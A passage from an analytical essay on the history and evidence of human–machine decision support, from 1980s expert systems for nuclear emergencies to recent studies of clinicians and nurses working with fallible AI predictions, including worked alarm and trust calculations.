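Woods, Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett drew the same contrast that year but called the second kind of aid an "instrument". Vicente (1987) summarises their definitions in *The Role of Information Technology in Emergency Management*. A cognitive prosthesis replaces or remedies a deficiency, and most existing expert systems fitted that description. A cognitive instrument is a tool that a competent practitioner decides how to use. The main argument for instruments was unanticipated variability, meaning situations that the designers did not foresee. In such a situation the user has to make up for the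 machine's failure, and someone who has only been entering data and approving answers is badly placed to do so.

In the 1986 book, Rasmussen similarly wanted designers to analyse the demands of a task so that users could meet them in whatever way suited their abilities and preferences. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, revives the idea for present-day AI, arguing for reasoning tools that people can direct and use to explore before they reach a conclusion.

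### The Halden plan for nuclear emergencies

In September 1987, Kim Vicente, who worked at Risø, applied the distinction to NKA/INF, a project developing guidelines and a prototype for a computer system to help manage nuclear emergencies. The specification came from the Halden Reactor Project. Hollnagel had left Halden two years earlier, and Vicente's report does not mention him.

The planners intended to build the system in three stages. They would first connect the emergency centres so they could exchange messages, then add databases, and finally program in the reasoning that people in the organisation used. For this last stage they chose an expert system, which would select a rule, fetch plant data, wait for the user to supply anything missing, draw a conclusion, give advice and go on to the next rule. Vicente recognised this sequence as Woods's computer consultant.

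He set out six categories of computer support, from the one that leaves most to the user to the one that leaves nothing. An invented case, in which officials must decide whether to evacuate a village near a damaged reactor, shows the differences:

1. Data communication: every centre receives all the raw readings, from wind speed to pump pressures.
2. Filtered communication: the officials receive only the readings they need, such as wind and radiation.
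3. Tailored representation: the computer turns those readings into a map of the expected radiation dose in each village.
4. Tailored representation with context sensitivity: when the wind changes, the computer draws attention to the village now at risk and lists the evacuation routes that are still open.
5. Expert advice with an explanation facility: the computer recommends evacuating the village and gives the rules behind the recommendation.
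6. Full automation: the computer orders the evacuation.

The Halden plan belonged in the fifth category, and Vicente preferred the fourth. He started from the guidelines of Bobrow and colleagues and found that emergency management did not meet most of them. The problem does not exist until an accident has happened, so no expert has solved it many times. The relevant knowledge is spread over several organisations, whose members need to understand one another's intentions. The data are uncertain and the situation keeps changing.

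He then checked the planners' list of requirements. They wanted the system to show each centre the relevant data, estimate the reliability of measurements, display what other centres were doing and keep registers of available resources. Vicente argued that the fourth category could provide everything on the list. His argument is convincing for most items, but the list also included advice and guidance on request, which sounds much more like the fifth category. His examples of the fourth category, such as a shortened list of possible actions, cover at most part of that requirement.

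Vicente also noted that two other emergency systems, one Japanese and one American, were not built around expert systems. Two projects are weak evidence, and the Japanese one did use an expert system to diagnose the state of the plant. That was compatible with his view, since he objected to making an expert system the computer's overall role but accepted that one might perform a specific function within a larger system.

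He doubted that the planners would change course so late, so he added three recommendations in case they kept the expert system:

- Where possible, derive the rules from first principles instead of rules of thumb. In the cooling example, a rule that water leaving the tank must arrive somewhere would reveal a burst pipe that the original three rules missed.
- Make the whole structure of inference visible, including the justification for each rule. An operator could then see that the advice to change tanks presupposes an intact pipe.
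- Show the strategy by which the program chooses its goals and their order. An operator could then tell whether it had ruled out a leak or never looked for one.

Vicente thought these changes would let users recognise when the program's rules of thumb did not apply. The recommendations make his fifth category much more like an instrument, and he warned readers not to take the distinction too strictly. He called it a simplification that helped to identify pitfalls, and he used the metaphor because it made the argument clearer. In a more rigorous account, taken from Rasmussen, the label does not matter, and the designer has to divide the work so that neither the person nor the computer faces demands beyond its resources.

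### What the disagreement depends on

If operators could always recognise a wrong answer, a machine expert would be hard to improve on, since they could accept its good advice and take over for the rest. The builders had some reason to think people would catch the errors. Woods himself noted that developing an expert system depends heavily on people who can detect and correct its errors, and at Digital a group sorted the reported problems and assigned someone to fix each type. But those people were looking for errors as part of their job, while operators have to spot a mistake before they act on it, and a damaged reactor costs more than a wrongly configured computer.

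The frequency of unforeseen situations matters just as much. Suppose that a machine expert is right in 95 per cent of foreseen cases and 20 per cent of unforeseen ones, and that its users accept every answer. Suppose also that operators with a good display are right in 85 per cent of foreseen cases and 60 per cent of unforeseen ones. The machine expert then gives more correct decisions overall as long as fewer than 20 per cent of cases are unforeseen. If a mistake in an unforeseen case does ten times as much harm as one in a foreseen case, the machine expert does less harm overall only while fewer than about 2.4 per cent of cases are unforeseen. These figures are invented, but they show how the builders could be right about computer orders and Woods about reactor accidents.

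Finally, the sides measured different things. The MYCIN study scored the program's choices, and many developers treated users' acceptance of those choices as a separate problem. Woods wanted to score the user and program together. His standard is the right one wherever a person makes the final decision, but it is harder to apply because the result depends on who the users are and how long they have worked with the machine. A trial held soon after installation would miss any loss of skill, because the operators would have learned to diagnose faults without the machine.

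## Do operators do better with a fallible machine? Evidence from 1987 to 2026

Woods wanted researchers to judge the person and the machine together, and in 1987 Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods did so in a study of technicians diagnosing faults with a typical expert system. Vicente summarised the study the same year, and Woods and colleagues returned to it in 1994. According to both accounts, the technicians and the program worked badly together when a case departed from what the program's designers had expected.

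### Technicians with an expert system

The program controlled the session, as Woods's imaginary consultant did. A technician could passively supply the data it asked for or take a more active role, by forming a theory of the fault, questioning the program's requests and stepping in when it went wrong. Vicente lists three situations in which users ran into trouble:

- The fault was outside the program's competence.
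- The user had to adapt the usual approach to special conditions.
- The user had to recover from an error, either the program's or their own.

In an invented case, the program asks whether a relay clicks when the technician presses a switch. It does, but the room is noisy and the technician answers no. The program then asks questions about the relay's power supply, and every reading is normal. A passive technician keeps answering, but an active one notices that a dead relay doesn't fit with a working power supply and tries the switch again. To correct the error, the technician must know what the program is checking for and be able to change an earlier answer.

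Woods and colleagues called this machine-led way of working "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". Any diagnosing users did themselves ran alongside the dialogue and did not affect it.

Neither summary gives the number of technicians, their success rate or a comparison with technicians working alone. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of trouble people have with a machine expert, but it doesn't show that the technicians would have found more faults without one. They were also repairing equipment, not running a plant. Woods, who had predicted these difficulties in 1985, was one of the three researchers.

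### Nuclear crews with written instructions

Most of the evidence from process control concerns paper procedures. Woods and colleagues thought that written procedures and an expert system's advice both fail when people follow them by rote in a situation that the writer did not foresee. Researchers had observed nuclear operators using paper instructions in simulated and real accidents. Some operators kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others realised that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. So an active operator can fail too, and a designer who gives operators more freedom must also help them use it.

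A burst tube in a reactor's steam generator shows how much one missing reading can matter. Radioactive water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit into a second circuit that should be clean. Radiation monitors on the second circuit normally detect the leak, so the diagnosis is quick and reliable. But if a power failure has just disabled those monitors, the crew sees only low pressure and low water level, which fit several kinds of leak. The best remaining clue is an unusually high water level in one steam generator, which takes time to develop.

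Woods and colleagues report that experienced crews took much longer over such cases, both in real accidents and in simulators. A program with a rule about radiation would also have difficulty with them, but the crews' delays count partly against the critics of expert systems, who relied on people to cope when a machine could not. Woods and others also built a computer model of an operator's reasoning that gave the same result, so designers may be able to predict some of these difficulties before they install an aid.

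Explanations can help people follow instructions. In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes with a bare list of steps than with material that related the steps to the circuit's structure and function. This was a simple assembly task, but the result supports Vicente's advice to show users the reasons behind a program's rules.

Some evidence about responsibility without authority also comes from a working nuclear plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's managers required staff to follow every written procedure word for word, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that workers could get into trouble for breaking a bad procedure or for following it. They developed a covert way of working, which one called "doing what the boss wanted,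 not what he said". Woods and colleagues considered the research on this problem limited but consistent. Hirschhorn's case involved written rules rather than an expert system, so it suggests how people may react to a system they cannot safely overrule, but not how often they would.

### What an alarm is worth

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a simpler partnership that already existed in control rooms, cockpits and automated factories. An automatic detector compares plant readings with normal values and raises an alarm if they differ enough. A person then looks at the alarm and the other data and decides whether the fault is real and what to do about it.

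Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 95 per cent of faults but also gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound checks. In 100,000 checks, it will catch 95 of the 100 faults and raise 4,995 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is right is 95 / (95 + 4,995), or about 1.9 per cent. If the detector gives false alarms on only 1 per cent of sound checks and still catches 95 per cent of faults, that chance rises to 95 / (95 + 999), or about 8.7 per cent.

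Even the first detector is informative. Its alarm is 19 times as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't (95 per cent against 5), so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 19. If the operator has no other evidence, the probability of a fault rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. But an operator who has noticed other signs of trouble, and already puts the probability at 10 per cent, should raise it to 68 per cent. The same alarm can therefore justify a second look in one case and immediate action in another. Woods concluded that a person should treat the machine's output as evidence or testimony, to be weighed with other evidence.

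He also reported that this evidence loses value rapidly if the detector is biased for or against reporting a fault, even when it is sensitive. The bias comes from the threshold at which the alarm sounds. If the readings vary in the usual bell-shaped way, moving the threshold of the first detector has these effects over 100,000 checks:

| Threshold | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
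|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | about 16,700 | 0.6% |
| Middle | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| High | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |

The detector is equally good at telling faults from sound checks in all three rows. An engineer anxious to miss nothing might choose the low threshold, which catches four more faults than the middle one but raises nearly 12,000 more false alarms. Catching 95 faults with only 999 false alarms would require a better detector.

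The operator's workload matters as well. If the detector makes one check a minute, the middle threshold produces about 73 alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would take about six hours, and a control room has many detectors. An operator with that many alarms will probably examine them less carefully or start to ignore them.

Adding an operator can make the results better or worse than the machine's alone. If the operator confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones, the operator and machine together act on 85 or 86 of the 100 faults, compared with 95 if the plant shut down automatically at every alarm. But they make only about 250 unnecessary shutdowns instead of 4,995. On these figures the pair does better unless a missed fault is more than about 500 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. A fault that could damage a reactor core may well be that bad, in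 which case automatic shutdown would be better.

In principle the pair can also detect more than either member alone. Signal detection theory measures sensitivity by how far apart the readings for faulty and sound cases lie, relative to their spread. The first detector has a sensitivity of about 3.3, and a person who caught 84 per cent of faults and raised false alarms on 16 per cent of sound checks would have one of about 2.0. If their errors are independent and somebody combines their evidence perfectly, the joint sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities, about 3.8. That is enough to catch 97 per cent of faults with false alarms on under 3 per cent of sound checks.

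People may fall well short of this ideal. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* starts from the finding that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help them. Participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The researchers compared the results with models of how people might combine the aid's advice with their own judgement, from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. This is a better test than asking whether the aid helped, because people can do better with an aid than alone and still waste most of the information it gives them.

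### Matching trust to competence

In a 1987 paper in the same journal issue as the study of technicians, Bonnie Muir argued that a person's trust in a machine should match its competence. Operators who trust a machine too little miss out on its good advice, and those who trust it too much repeat its mistakes. By this standard, developers who tried to make users accept their programs had the wrong goal, because users should accept a program's advice only when it is right.

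A program's competence also varies from case to case. The invented machine expert was right in 95 per cent of foreseen cases and 20 per cent of unforeseen ones. If one case in ten is unforeseen, it is right 87.5 per cent of the time overall. An operator who learns this average and applies it to every case will trust the program slightly too little in foreseen cases and far too much in an unforeseen emergency. Experience won't easily correct this, because such emergencies are rare.

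The operator therefore needs some sign of which kind of case this is. Woods and colleagues give the example of a pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when circulation is poor. If it shows 80 per cent, the anaesthetist has to decide whether the patient is in danger or the reading is false, and seeing the patient's circulation would help more than knowing the device's average accuracy. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) cites recent work on alarm displays that help people judge whether a machine is fit for the situation, even when it cannot explain its output.

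### Nurses with good and bad predictions

The closest modern successor to the 1987 study is in medicine, and Woods worked on both. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested three AI aids for recognising patients who were about to have an emergency. The aids included combinations of recommendations and explanations. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from the nursing leadership organisation AONL. They monitored patients remotely in a simulated setting and judged how likely each was to need urgent care.

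The participants did 50 to 60 per cent better when the AI's predictions were more accurate, but their performance fell sharply when the prediction was wrong. They evidently used the predictions but could not reliably filter out the bad ones, as Woods had feared in 1985.

The result also supports the builders of such systems. If a wrong prediction did as much harm as a right one did good, the aid would be worth having if it was right more than half the time. Even if a wrong prediction did ten times as much harm, the aid would be worth having if it was right in more than 10 cases out of 11. A designer can make this calculation from the algorithm's failure rate and how badly people do when it fails, but a test that reports only average performance leaves out how badly they do in those cases.

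Dane Morey, the first author, drew a stricter conclusion in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*. Morey said that "an AI algorithm can never be perfect", so the people and the AI together must be able to cope when the AI performs poorly. That requirement is sensible for both hospitals and power plants. But nearly all the participants were students, who had less experience to draw on when challenging a prediction. A reactor operator with years of training might catch more errors, or might have learned to rely on a system that had nearly always been right.

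### When the machine knows more than the person

Filtering becomes harder as machines improve. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received both safe and unsafe recommendations from an AI. The researchers chose unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists checked them. The researchers acknowledge that a critic could still dispute which recommendations were safe, because there is no definitive correct treatment for sepsis.

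They also raise a problem that Woods's early machine experts seldom posed. A system that learns to treat patients better than current practice will sometimes recommend something a doctor would not have done. If it gives no reason, the doctor cannot easily tell a better idea from a dangerous one. A doctor who rejects every unusual recommendation will block some mistakes, but also the improvements the system was meant to bring. The machine alone could then do better, on average, than the doctor and machine together.

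*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) accepts that AI outperforms people in some games and some kinds of medical diagnosis, and that machines can win easily through speed and capacity when time is very short or the amount of data is very large. For tasks like these, asking a person to approve every answer may only add delay and mistakes. The paper still predicts that people and machines will do best together in complex work, on the assumption that each will always know or notice something the other cannot. One reason it gives is that it is difficult to train a system on rare combinations of events. But this is a prediction, and it becomes less secure as machines gain access to more of the evidence that only people used to have.

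The same paper notes that newer systems can perform some tasks they were not explicitly trained to do, which weakens the 1980s critics' argument that expert systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee. But a learned system can still fail when conditions differ from its training data, and its users may have even less warning than someone reading an expert system's rule trace.

An AI can also use the person's judgement as evidence. CONCERN, a hospital warning system, calculates an hourly risk score partly from how often and when nurses check on a patient, since nurses tend to watch a patient more closely when they sense something is wrong. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial in ordinary hospital care that randomly assigned whole groups of patients to have the system or not. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, credits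 the system with faster interventions and better outcomes.

The software is then an expert system in reverse, passing the staff's suspicions on to the rest of the team. This is one of the better arguments against treating alerts and human judgement as rivals. However, the calculation of ideal joint sensitivity requires the score and the nurse to be independent, and they are not. If a nurse suspects nothing and makes no extra checks, the system loses part of its evidence just when a second opinion would be most useful.

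### Tools that people direct

Some recent systems are closer to what Woods called instruments. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records in ordinary language. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* cites one doctor's report that it found crucial information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team including six pathologists reach a definite diagnosis. The clinicians chose the question and made the diagnosis. A single success doesn't show how often such a tool misses something, and the article also describes hospital AI projects that stalled because of faulty algorithms or poor implementation.

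Fault diagnosis has changed in a similar way since 1987. *Chat Debugging* (2026) is an exploratory study of people who use a conversational AI to find faults in analogue electronic circuits. It starts from psychological research on people troubleshooting alone, who must think of possible causes as they learn how the system works, test it, locate the fault and repair it. Experts save time by ruling out large parts of the circuit early, which requires a well-organised picture of its layout or functions. With an AI partner, users could decide what to test next and get suggestions of causes they hadn't considered, whereas the technicians of 1987 had to follow the program's order of questions.

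Industrial workers have tried such assistants too, though in manufacturing rather than process control. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) reports four rounds of research. In the first, six operators spoke to an assistant over three days while a researcher secretly or openly played its part, following a script based on the best language software of the time. Two managers and a technician watched some of the sessions, and the researchers collected 18 comments. Later versions used live data from a simulated production line, answered questions using factory documents and explained their advice on machine settings. The study recorded what operators thought of these functions but didn't measure whether they made better decisions, and operators may have been less frank when managers were in the room.

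Anyone can now ask a general-purpose language model to criticise a plan or predict an action's effects, two of the kinds of help that Woods wanted in 1985. His version depended on a program that could calculate the plant's behaviour. A language model can produce a plausible answer from what it has learned about similar plants, without calculating how the operator's own plant would behave. If it is connected to a simulator, it can turn the operator's question into a simulation run and report the result.
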